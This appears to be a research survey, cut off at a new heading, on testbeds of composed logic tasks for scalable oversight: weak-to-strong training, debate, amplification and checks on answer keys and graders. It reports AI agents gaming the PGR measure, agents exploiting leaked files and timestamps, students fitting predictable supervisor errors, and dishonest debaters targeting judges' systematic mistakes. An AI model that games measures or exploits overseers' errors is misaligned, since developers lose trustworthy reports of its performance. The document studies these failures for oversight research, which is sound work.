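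Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. They then added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when it disagrees with the labels. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Passing the labels up through intermediate-sized models helped. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students recovered only about 10% of the gap.

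They also found that students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the peak of true accuracy added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language tasks, but a developer without the true answers couldn't do this. A testbed makes it easier to stop this way by mistake because the true answers are known, so the experimenter should choose when to stop using only the weak labels.

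### Choosing the supervisor's mistakes

A small model makes whatever mistakes it makes. On composed tasks, the experimenter can write the mistakes into the labels instead. Take four-module tasks built from the earlier 20-variable SAT modules, in which a randomly picked output variable gives each module's bit. Here are three artificial supervisors:

- One gives the wrong bit for a random 10% of modules.
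- One is always right on the easiest 80% of modules and flips a coin on the hardest 20%.
- One gives the wrong bit whenever the output variable is number 7 or number 13, and is otherwise right.

All three supervisors get 90% of modules and 70.5% of whole tasks right. If training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's label, a student that always gives the right answer matches 70.5% of labels under each supervisor. The supervisors differ in which other student behaviors would earn as much reward.

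| Supervisor's mistakes | Best a student can do by following the mistakes | What the labels favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Nothing to follow | Right answers |
| Coin flips on hard modules | 70.5%, by guessing on hard modules | Neither |
| Fixed rule | 100%, by learning the rule | Copying the supervisor |

In the middle row, about 41% of tasks (0.8⁴) contain no hard module, and all their labels are correct. On the other 59%, the label is effectively random, so any answer matches it half the time, and a student loses nothing by never learning to solve hard modules. More training data therefore pushes the student towards the truth with the first supervisor and away from it with the third. To see which way a student went, the experimenter scores it separately on modules whose output variable is number 7 or 13. A student that copied the rule will get nearly all of them wrong.

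Burns and colleagues tested the two extremes with simple classifiers on science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could imitate it exactly, the student barely improved on it. When they replaced the supervisor's labels with randomly corrupted ones of the same accuracy, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. They also corrupted the language benchmarks in several ways, for example by flipping the labels of random questions or of the longest ones. PGR varied widely even when label accuracy was the same. In the most extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into the question. The average PGR fell from its usual level of around 0.2 to 0.002, and the confidence term raised it only to 0.046.

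A high PGR is easy to get when the errors are random, and Burns and colleagues warn that random errors are very unlike the ones people would make. Such a result shows that the training works, but the real test is training on errors produced by the fixed rule.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for linear learners. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In another example, two situations can't be told apart without true answers, because the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are all the same. Yet training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. Fine-tuning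 a language model isn't linear, so the exact results don't carry over, but the example shows why the experimenter needs some true answers to tell whether a student has improved. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors misled by a feature that only happens to accompany the right answer. In its model, the student picks up fewer such features from a supervisor that encodes them differently.

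Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* proposes testbeds for cases where the developer's proxy reward R, such as whether human raters think an answer is right, differs systematically from the true reward R*. The danger arises when the model can predict the difference, R − R*. Anthropic compares the model to a student with a less intelligent teacher, who learns to write answers that get high marks despite knowing they are flawed.

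With the fixed-rule supervisor, R is 1 when the answer matches the label and R* is 1 when the answer is right. The experimenter knows which 29.5% of tasks R and R* disagree on, and can also choose how hard the disagreement is to predict. The fixed rule makes it easy, because anyone can see which variable is number 7. If the supervisor instead errs whenever at least 13 of the 20 values in the solution are true, only a student that can solve the module can exploit the error. This is closer to the situation Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wants techniques that use the model to build a better proxy, and here the experimenter can score any new proxy by how often it agrees with R*.

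### Weak teachers on logic puzzles

Recent work on reasoning models often gives the student more than a label. In on-policy distillation, the student writes out a solution, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested this on four kinds of generated puzzle in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*. One was Knights and Knaves, in which the solver works out who is lying and who is telling the truth. The 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 57.5% of these puzzles. The 8-billion-parameter student started at 11.0% and averaged 55.0% across five points in training.

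Across the four puzzles, the student improved quickly and then levelled off near the teacher's average. It levelled off there because a student can perfectly satisfy the training objective only by copying the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. The extra detail in the teacher's signal speeds up learning but also makes the teacher easier to imitate.

Park and colleagues' own method reached 73.3% on the same puzzles. But it uses a program with access to the right answers to reward the student, and the teacher only determines which updates to strengthen. The method is useful for passing skills between generations of models, but it doesn't test oversight, because a developer who has such a program doesn't need a weak supervisor.

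*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the student without the program. The student's reward is the change that reinforcement learning made in the small teacher, measured on the student's own solutions. In Park and colleagues' comparison, this method averaged 49.2% on Knights and Knaves, below the teacher, and a related method averaged 59.5%, just above the teacher. The teacher had learned from true answers, so the student's training still depended on them indirectly.

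A different approach is to throw out bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is right, and keeps only the labels predicted to be right. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, students trained on the remaining labels did about as well as students trained on true answers. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler filter that kept the supervisor's most confident labels, but it helped only when the labels were very bad (around 60% accurate). Testing such filters on the three artificial supervisors would show where they work. A filter can probably find the modules on which a supervisor is guessing, but it may miss the errors of a supervisor that confidently applies a wrong rule.

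Agents that optimize for PGR can game it. Anthropic had two researchers spend seven days on weak-to-strong methods for a chat dataset, using small Qwen models as teacher and student, and they reached a PGR of 0.23. A group of Claude agents then worked for five more days, or 800 combined hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's technical post reports that the agents gamed the measure in ways the company had not anticipated, and The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production. With composed tasks, the experimenter can freeze the best method and score it once on fresh tasks with an error rule that the agents never saw.

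### Correct labels on small tasks

Supervisors who can't label large tasks may still be able to label small ones perfectly. In easy-to-hard training, the student learns from correct labels on tasks with few modules, and the experimenter tests it on tasks with many. The student has no wrong labels to copy, so the experiment tests only whether its skill extends to larger tasks. The experimenter needs to compare the student's score with those of the strong model before training and a copy trained on true answers to the large tasks.

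Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable as tasks get longer. A model that gets 95% of four-module parity tasks right should get about 83% of 16-module tasks right if it solves each module as well as before. A score of 83% therefore means that the model has fully extended the skill to the longer task, while a score near 50% would mean that it is doing little better than guessing.

Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, using the difficulty ratings from a puzzle website. They trained models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Other early work that Anthropic cites includes 2024 papers by Hase and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues.

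Newer experiments suggest that how tasks get harder matters. In Countdown, the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained small models on puzzles with three or four numbers. The larger model solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% of those with six, though the scoring was generous, counting a puzzle as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models on chains of exactly three functions and tested them on chains of two to eight. Models trained only to imitate worked solutions quickly became less accurate as the chains got longer. Adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new combinations by about 40 percentage points on average, and by about 44 on single functions, which the models had never seen on their own.

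Models do worse when the harder puzzles need a new strategy. Shahid and Rothe trained three models on easy and moderate puzzles from four classic games. The hard puzzles used the same basic moves in unfamiliar sequences, and all three models solved fewer than 25% of them. But models can also fail when problems become more complex without needing a new strategy. In one family of mathematics problems in *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy on difficulty level 5 was 3% both before and after training on levels 1 to 4.

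Writing out the reasoning doesn't always help either. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models to decide whether statements in propositional logic are true, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. Models that wrote out their reasoning generalised well when the problems were varied and the proofs relatively short, but did worse than models that answered directly when the problems were similar and the proofs long.

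An experimenter with composed tasks can separate these cases by running two tests, one that adds modules and one that makes each module harder while keeping the number of modules fixed. Most real tasks probably become harder in both ways at once, so success on the first test alone would be weak evidence.

### Combining answers to subquestions

Easy-to-hard training hopes that the skill will extend by itself. In 2018, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* described a way to extend it deliberately. This appears to be the first oversight experiment built on composition. The method, iterated amplification, works as follows:

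1. The supervisor splits a question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer them.
3. The supervisor combines the answers.
4. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions that the supervisor can answer without help. Once it can answer those, the supervisor can use it to answer slightly harder ones. Training never includes the true answers to hard questions.

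Each of the five tasks grew from size 8 to size 64 during training. A hand-coded program acted as the supervisor, and a second model learned to imitate it, which kept the number of calls to the program low.

| Task | How the supervisor splits it | Calls to the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply a shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times | Apply it half as many times, twice | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined through others | Find the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
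| Find the label of the group a point belongs to | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest path length between two points | Find the first step, then ask about the rest | 24,000 |
| Add up a function's values over a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

For example, to apply a shuffle 13 times, the supervisor asks for the result of six applications, asks for six more on that result, and then applies the shuffle once itself.

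The model trained by amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Training on true answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only thousands or tens of thousands of examples of how to split and combine questions.

The supervisor was limited but never wrong, because the program always split questions and combined answers correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people could do the same for real work, as its report acknowledges. The method can also be fragile. By the parity formula, the error rate nearly doubles each time the program combines two halves, so a 1% error rate on single modules becomes 13.8% on 16 modules. An experimenter could extend the original study by making the program combine answers wrongly in a known fraction of cases.

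### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

The 2018 model was trained from scratch, so all its abilities came from that training. A modern strong model may already have learned to solve SAT formulas and grid puzzles during pretraining. The weak labels would then only have to indicate which skill to use, and almost any labels might be enough for that.

Burns and colleagues regard this kind of elicitation as the goal, because the supervisor of a superhuman model can't teach it anything new. But they worry that elicitation is artificially easy today. Current models were trained on many human answers to the test questions or similar ones, whereas nobody will have written down the answers that only a superhuman model can give. For their largest models, five solved examples in the prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning on true labels. On chess, some students with very weak supervisors did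 worse than the same model before fine-tuning.

Every weak-to-strong experiment therefore needs the strong model's score without weak labels. Suppose the strong model in the invented case scores 84% when just asked the question. The PGR is still 0.59, but the weak labels have raised the score by only one percentage point.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can raise a model's score while teaching it very little. After reinforcement learning on eight mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 29.7 percentage points on a standard mathematics test. A larger Qwen model gained 21 points on the same test after training on eight puzzles about graphs, which can hardly have taught it mathematics.

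They also replaced some of the right answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept most of their gains even with 70% of the labels wrong. On the graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, performance fell once half the labels were wrong. The graph experiments used larger models and fewer problems, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A more direct test used a Llama model that had failed to learn from weak supervision. After further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then training on worked reasoning, it improved with 70% of the labels wrong. With the same training on worked reasoning but no extra pretraining, it did not. How well a model tolerates wrong labels thus seems to depend heavily on what it already knows.

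Theory suggests the same. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a simple model in which the student learns a task's easy features from its teacher and the hard ones from its own broader pretraining.

Changing the details of a familiar puzzle is a poor way to remove this advantage. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models of the time on slightly altered versions of well-known puzzles, and the models often repeated the reasoning for the original. A model that does this in a weak-to-strong experiment is still relying on prior knowledge, but of the wrong puzzle.

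Newly invented rules give a cleaner test, as long as nobody tells the models the rules. Suppose a secret table determines a module's bit from three values in its solution, with one row for each of the eight combinations. The experimenter picks the table at random from the 70 that contain four 0s and four 1s, and generates modules so that all eight combinations are equally common. Without labels, even a perfect solver scores 50% on each module, so any accuracy above that must come from the labels.

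Two supervisors can both be right on 87.5% of modules but affect the student differently. If a supervisor errs at random, the student can recover the true table by taking the most common label in each row. If it always gets the same row wrong, its labels exactly fit a table that differs from the true one in that row. When the true rule is secret, nothing in the student's pretraining favours the true table, so the student should copy the mistake. When the rule is familiar, such as "the bit is 1 if most of the three values are true", a strong model may recognise the wrong row as an error. The difference in accuracy on that row between the two rules shows how much the student's prior knowledge contributes.

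If the question states the new rule, the test measures whether the model can follow a written rule, which may be a skill it already has. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, had AI agents write new kinds of logic puzzle, each with a generator and a checking program, and expanded 400 kinds to 953. A new kind was accepted only after independent agents had solved samples from the text alone. A model that had not trained on the puzzles solved 60.5% of the original ones and 58.8% of the new ones at the first attempt, so models can evidently apply many unfamiliar rules by reading them. The answer keys are also less reliable than those from exhaustive search, because they come from a majority vote among programs that the agents wrote.

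A secret rule leaves the strong model knowing nothing about the task that its supervisor doesn't, unlike a superhuman model. To imitate a superhuman model, the experimenter can first teach the strong model the secret table through a different kind of question, using true answers, and then train it on weak labels in the usual format. The experimenter then knows what the model has learned and that it didn't come from human text, and can measure how much of it the weak labels bring out.

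## Finding shortcuts and faults before use

A wrong answer key or a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning can spoil any of these experiments. Composition also makes small faults worse. If one module in a thousand has the wrong bit, about 1.6% of 16-module parity tasks have the wrong key. Builders can catch most of these faults with a few quick checks, run in roughly this order.

| Check | Fault it catches | Sign of the fault |
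| --- | --- | --- |
| A separately written solver solves every module | Wrong key or second solution | A different answer, or more than one |
| A program turns the English back into logic | Mistranslated clue | The new formula isn't equivalent to the original |
| A model reads the wording without the clues | Hints in names, order or layout | Accuracy above chance |
| A simple classifier sees only counts | Leak from the generator | Accuracy above chance on single modules |
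| The judge sees only the final answers | Unbalanced or telltale answers | Accuracy above chance |
| The strong system works with one module missing | A module that doesn't matter | Accuracy stays above chance |
| The grader marks results of known status | Broken grader | It accepts a bad result or rejects a good one |

### Checking the answer key

The second solver should share no code with the one that produced the key. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (2026) reports that a separate backtracking program agreed with the stored records on all 320 puzzles sampled. A search that ran out of time never counted as proof that a solution was unique. This rule is easy to forget because "no second solution found" looks the same whether the search finished or timed out.

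A clean sample of 320 is still compatible with a true fault rate of about 0.9%. At that rate, 14% of 16-module tasks would contain a faulty module, so the builder of a composed task should check every module.

While assembling 14 handmade grid puzzles for *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that two of their original puzzles each had two valid solutions. In experimental results, this fault looks like a mistake by the strong system, but one sign of it is that several strong models may agree on an answer that differs from the key. The generator in *Taming the Search Space* (2026) repairs such puzzles by comparing the solutions and editing the grid where they differ. *BeyondBench* (2025) instead adds true clues until only one solution remains.

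### Translating formulas into prose

In *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned SAT formulas into 2,100 story puzzles. A language model invented each story and translated the clauses. A model then compared every sentence with its clause. As a second check, a model turned the story back into a formula, and a solver tested whether the two formulas were both solvable or both unsolvable. Wei and colleagues dropped every puzzle that failed either check.

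The clause translations were rated 97% accurate in a manual check of 100 of the remaining puzzles. In one error, the clause allowed Dr Brown to be on neither of two projects, but the English said that if he wasn't on one, he was on the other. If 97% of puzzles are free of such errors, only 61% of tasks made from 16 puzzles will be free of them.

Their solver check is weak because very different formulas can both have solutions. A stronger check would use the solver to search for values that satisfy one formula but not the other. If none exist, the formulas are equivalent.

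Even this check fails if the translation back into logic repeats the original mistake. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) deliberately added one error to each of a set of correct formulas. Small language models translated the formulas into English and back, and the check rejected a formula if the result wasn't equivalent to it. The check caught only 22% of the errors on one benchmark and 16% on another. On a third, with longer sentences, it caught 98.8% of errors but also rejected 99.1% of correct formulas. Larger models would presumably do better.

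Clark and Katz instead derive the possible meanings of each sentence from a hand-built English grammar and compare them with the formula. Their program made no mistakes on the same three tests, though on one benchmark it gave no verdict on 22% of the correct translations. Some sentences have more than one legitimate meaning. "Every student read a book" doesn't specify whether they all read the same book, so a builder has to reword it.

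Fixed sentence templates make finished questions much easier to check. Yang and colleagues used a separate program to read the English clues from the finished question instead of relying on the generator's record of them. When a check fails, a person still has to find out why. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) describes examining mismatches by hand, because the fault can lie in the reasoning, the translation or the dataset's labels.

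### Looking for shortcuts

*AuDiR* (2026) traces the wording-only check to tests of natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Models could classify a large share of the items without reading the premise. On multiple-choice tests, *BenchMarker* (2026) removes the question and has three models guess the answer from the choices alone. It takes a majority vote because single models give noisier results.

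To check a composed task for shortcuts, the builder deletes the clauses and keeps the story, the names and the question. Accuracy on a yes/no task should then be 50%, as it was for the text-only predictor in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning about images.

The statistical check tests for leaks inside the clauses, such as the tendency of planted formulas to agree with their solutions. A builder can train a simple classifier on how often each module's output variable appears plain and negated. The builder has to test it on single modules, because a test on whole parity tasks would miss a weak leak that a debater or student could still exploit by working through the modules one at a time.

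The answers-only check catches careless false answers. If the builder makes false lists of 16 bits by always changing a 1 to a 0, false lists will contain one fewer 1 on average than true ones. A judge who calls a list false whenever it has fewer than eight 1s would then be right 59.8% of the time without reading a clause. The check can also reveal that the honest debater speaks first too often.

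A model can score 50% by favoring one answer as well as by guessing at random. On the hardest *SATBench* puzzles, GPT-4o was right on 81.1% of those with a solution and 18.9% of those without, so it mostly answered "solvable" whether or not a solution existed. Scoring problems separately by their correct answer reveals this kind of bias.

Right answers can also rest on bad reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 83.0% of solvable puzzles, but its reasoning was valid on only 46.1%, according to a grading model that Wei and colleagues found to be 93% accurate. It is therefore worth reading some of the successful runs. *AGORA* (2026), a test of reasoning about workplace documents, inspected all 413 correct runs from the two strongest models and found no leaked answers or shortcuts.

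### Making every part necessary

If the strong system beats chance on a parity task with one module missing, the missing bit must be visible elsewhere, perhaps in a file name or a later module. For a majority question, the builder has to remove enough modules to leave the answer open, because a single missing bit usually doesn't change the majority.

*APIFlow-Bench* applies this check to long chains of subtasks. In each of its 467 generated tasks, an AI agent completes a job by calling a simulated web service. The longest tasks have 20 subtasks. To prevent long tasks from being solved as separate short ones, the generator makes some early subtasks produce an identifier that a later one needs. Where such a link exists, the builders run only the correct solution to the last subtask and require it to fail.

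This worked only partly. The links are sparse by design, and successful runs on the 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. Models completed 74.4% of these chains, although their accuracy on single subtasks predicted 41.4% if failures were independent. One reason is that the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on. The number of subtasks in a chain is therefore a poor measure of how much of it an agent has to do.

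### Testing the grader

A grader can be wrong even if the answer key is right. Before any model attempted a subtask, the builders of *APIFlow-Bench* ran its grader three times:

- on a blank attempt, which had to fail
- on the reference solution, which had to pass
- on the reference solution with the evidence for each check corrupted, which had to fail.

A grader that looks only for a non-empty answer would pass the first two tests but not the last.

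*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes similar probes for tasks in desktop and web software. The builders test each verifier (the program that grades the result) on an unfinished result, a correct one, a near miss with a single fault and a valid alternative. In one example, an agent has to report sales of 420 in the north and 380 in the south. The verifier should reject a report that gives only the total of 800, but accept either a table or a chart with both figures. If a verdict is wrong, they revise the verifier and repeat the probes before using the task. The example is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the probes find faults.

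When a SAT module has several solutions, the grader should test whether the submitted values satisfy the clauses. Comparing them with one stored solution would reject valid alternatives.

The grader for *APIFlow-Bench* passed these tests, but a reviewer who then tried to fool it found six faults. Four let wrong work pass. In one, an agent was supposed to page through a list to compute a total, but could read the total from a summary page. The other two caused the grader to reject correct work, for example because it required a currency unit that the agent had no way to know. All six were coding errors, not design flaws. Only one reviewer checked the grader, in a single pass, so more faults may remain.

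Assembly can also create faults that tests of the parts miss. A model had to solve each subtask at least three times in ten, but nobody ran this test on the assembled chains. Nineteen models later attempted each of the 226 chains five times, and 18 of the chains had no successful attempts. For these 18, the grader checked steps that the shortened instructions didn't mention. A reference solution passed, so the chains may just be hard, and the builders don't settle the cause. On the 20-subtask chains, including the suspect groups lowers the average pass rate from 74.4% to 60.9%. A builder of composed tasks should repeat the solvability test after joining the modules and investigate any task that every model fails.

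### Matching threats with controls

In *EA-Graph*, Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) planned their controls by listing what would go wrong if they used real software. They study coding agents that have checked a program against reference code and then receive an updated reference. The agent must say which of 96 program behaviours are still right, which the update affects, and which nobody can verify from what the agent received.

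| Threat in real projects | Control | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No complete answer key | Generate the code and key from one specification | Leftover files spoiled one extra world, which the team excluded |
| Version history shows every change | Replace the files without any history | Before this control, 19 of 24 sessions looked up the old version |
| Models may remember public code | Invent new names for every world | Nothing to recall |
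| One project gives one data point | Generate seven worlds with the same amount of change | Each condition ran only once per world, so luck and world difficulty remain mixed |
| Updates don't omit content on request | Withhold three definitions | No agent invented the missing content in 42 sessions |

Other shortcuts appeared only when agents ran. One agent used the files' modification times to see what had changed, so the team gave every file the same recent time. Another agent took this to mean that every file was new, so the team switched to the oldest time in the set.

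The question was also faulty. Agents had to identify which behaviours were affected by a change in "something they depend on", and they reasonably counted any change in a file that a behaviour used. On that reading, 81 to 91 of the 96 behaviours needed review, compared with 14 to 18 on the intended one. After Hsu and colleagues spelled out the criterion, the median F1 score of agents using the team's memory system rose from 0.67 to 1.00, with the same model and tools.

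One leak remained in the workspaces, which still contained compiled files from an older version. Two agents relied on these files, which lowered their scores to 0.694 and 0.718 because the files showed the wrong version. Two other agents noticed the files, rejected them as evidence and scored 1.000 and 0.970. A leak can therefore lower a baseline score as well as raise it.

### Leaked items and memorised generators

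Published items can end up in training data. Builders often include a canary, a unique string that lets developers filter the files out and lets others test whether a model has seen them. Hsu and colleagues publish the design of their generator but share the generated worlds and answers only on request. They put a different canary in each recipient's copy so they can tell whose copy leaked if a canary turns up in public.

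To test for leaked items, the experimenter compares the model's accuracy on published items with its accuracy on fresh ones made by the same generator with the same settings. Clearly higher accuracy on the published items suggests that the model has memorized their answers.

Testing a model on fresh items from the same generator won't reveal whether it has learned the generator's patterns, because the fresh items share them. To check for this, the builder can train a small model on thousands of labelled items, then test it on items from a second generator that somebody else wrote for the same kind of puzzle. If the model scores 80% on fresh items from the first generator and 55% on items from the second, most of its skill comes from the first generator's patterns. The two generators must match in difficulty, or the drop may only reflect harder puzzles.

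### Models that solve every level

A strong system that solves every level may have found a shortcut. By the parity formula, a system that gets 99% of modules right should get only 64% of 64-module tasks right, if its mistakes are independent. If its accuracy on those tasks stays at 99%, it may be running a solver, making almost no mistakes, or using a leak. Reading its transcripts should help identify which.

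A judge who also solves every level is a more serious problem, because no protocol can then show an improvement.

The study by Hsu and colleagues shows how tied scores weaken a statistical test. With a smaller model, their memory system beat both alternatives in all seven worlds. The chance of one system winning all seven by luck is 2/2⁷, or 1.6%. With a stronger model, the memory system had a perfect score in every world, but the alternatives often did too. Removing ties left only four worlds for one comparison and three for the other. Even if the memory system won all of them, the p-values could be no lower than 2/2⁴ = 0.125 and 2/2³ = 0.25, so neither comparison could have been significant.

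Harder settings are the obvious way to separate models with similar scores, but requiring success on repeated attempts can also help. Across all tasks in *APIFlow-Bench*, the 19 models' scores ranged from 85% to 92% when one success in five attempts was enough, and from 42% to 86% when all five had to succeed.

Very low scores also need checking. In Usmanova and colleagues' study, some baseline results need rescoring because the program that read the models' answers was faulty. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generated test of argumentation, counts cut-off and missing answers separately, which helps distinguish format failures from reasoning failures.

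### How many items to run

Suppose a judge is right about 75% of the time, and the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two protocols. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If each protocol gets its own items, the number needed per protocol is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 1,176

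The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each protocol needs about 1,200 independent items. Because the difference is squared, detecting a 2.5-point difference takes four times as many.

A paired design runs both protocols on the same items. Only the items that one protocol gets right and the other gets wrong help show which protocol is better. Suppose one protocol alone is right on 10% of items and the other alone on 5%. The verdicts then differ on 15% of items, and the experimenter needs about 2.8² × 0.15 / 0.05² = 470 items. If the verdicts were unrelated, they would differ on about 37.5% of items, and the experimenter would again need about 1,200. Pairing therefore helps most when the same items are hard under both protocols.

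An AI judge can evaluate both versions without remembering the first, but a human judge can't, so different people have to judge the two versions. Each person works under both protocols, but on different items.

These numbers assume independent items, and variants of one seed aren't independent. Renaming the variables or rewording the story gives a new text but leaves the same problem, so a judge who fails one variant will probably fail the others. With m variants per seed and a correlation of r between their results, the number of items is worth only

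items / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 1,200 items are made as ten variants of each of 120 seeds, and results for variants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, the items provide about as much statistical information as 218 independent items. The simplest way to account for this is to average the results for each seed and treat the seeds as the sample.

Repeated runs have the same problem. Each model in *APIFlow-Bench* attempted the 20-subtask chains 55 times, five times in each of 11 generated worlds. Treating these attempts as independent would have made the error margins about half as wide as they should be. The leading model passed 72.7%, with a 90% interval from 45.5% to 90.9%, and the intervals for all 19 models overlapped.

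Reusing modules also links tasks. If a builder makes 1,200 tasks of 16 modules each from a pool of 200, each module appears in 96 tasks on average. If one module's bit is wrong, the answer key is reversed for every task containing that module, or about 8% of the test. Modules are easy to generate, so builders have little reason to reuse them.

### What to publish

A report on a testbed should include:

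- The generator, with its version, the programs that check its output and the grader.
- The seeds for every item used. The builder can keep the seeds of a held-out set private and publish a cryptographic hash, which later proves that nobody changed them.
- The difficulty settings, including the size and number of modules, the composition rule, and the judge's time limit and tools.
- The judge's accuracy alone and with only the answer, separately for each right answer, along with the number of unfinished verdicts.
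- The failed checks, including how many items each one rejected, which faults remain and which planned checks nobody ran. *APIFlow-Bench* lists its 18 suspect chains, but its builders kept no record of how many subtasks each check rejected.

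## How far results from artificial tasks carry over

A testbed can pass every check in the previous section and still predict little about how well people would supervise real work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate on code and grid puzzles, and describes transfer to tasks that no program can check as a hypothesis. A parity question about 16 formulas is further from real work than either code or grid puzzles.

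Failures on composed tasks are more informative than successes. If a judge goes wrong when every claim is exact and the honest debater knows the answer, it is unlikely to do better with vaguer claims. But composed tasks can be harder than real ones in some respects. Prover-estimator debate, for example, could fail on parity, where one wrong bit reverses the answer, and still work on real conclusions that survive a few errors. Before giving up on a protocol, the experimenter should also try it with a more forgiving composition rule, such as majority.

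### Vague claims and undivided tasks

A set of values either satisfies a SAT clause or breaks it, but two good lawyers may disagree about whether ten days is enough under a contract that requires "reasonable notice."

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Experts can verify success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, and they agree about it. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise buses in pictures, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. A testbed therefore loses less by leaving out vagueness than by leaving out systematic errors in human judgment.

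Real tasks also don't come divided into modules. Someone reviewing a contract has to decide what the parts are, and a dishonest debater can draw the boundaries so that the flaw falls between two parts. A builder can partly test for this by shuffling the clauses of a composed task and renaming the variables. The modules should share some variables, because otherwise a program can recover them immediately. Comparing labelled and shuffled versions of the same task then shows how much a protocol depends on having the task divided in advance.

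The shuffled version tests whether debaters can find the parts, but not whether the judge can weigh them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a safety assessment for a new AI system, part of which might be deciding how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model is. Dividing the assessment doesn't remove that judgment, but it still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. How often this is true in alignment research is an open question.

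### Errors that a debater can look for

Many of the calculations in earlier sections assume that a judge's mistakes are random. But people share many of their mistakes, and a trained debater can learn where they are. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol for a human who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. One debater argues for a claim, and the other attacks it and may overwrite the human's answers on up to the same fraction of questions. If the claim survives, its supporting argument doesn't depend on any small set of human answers being right.

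The error rate ε depends on which questions one counts. A person may be wrong on 5% of the questions people normally ask, but wrong on most of the questions that trained debaters steer towards.

A composed task can show the size of this effect. Suppose a feature of the wording, present in one module out of 20, makes the judge accept any solution to that module. If a dishonest proposer falsifies a random module and the critic points to it, the judge catches the lie 95% of the time. A proposer that has learned the feature will falsify a module that has it whenever the task contains one. A 16-module task contains at least one such module 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), so the judge now catches only 44% of lies, although neither the judge nor the tasks have changed.

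In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. Irving replies that larger teams with more time can give better answers to some questions. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol stops making progress and then lower it a little, though this sets ε by competitiveness rather than safety. Wei Dai also doubts that honest debaters could win many debates under this rule. For example, if the question is whether a particular program ever stops, the attacker only has to overwrite the answers about closely related programs, which are a tiny fraction of all programs.

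Composed tasks let the experimenter write a systematic error into an AI judge and then measure how much trained debaters raise the error rate, but they can't reveal which errors people actually make. They also prevent evaluators from succeeding through knowledge the models lack, because nobody has such knowledge of a freshly generated formula. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight protocols succeeding. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so the success may not last.

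### What persuasion has to work with

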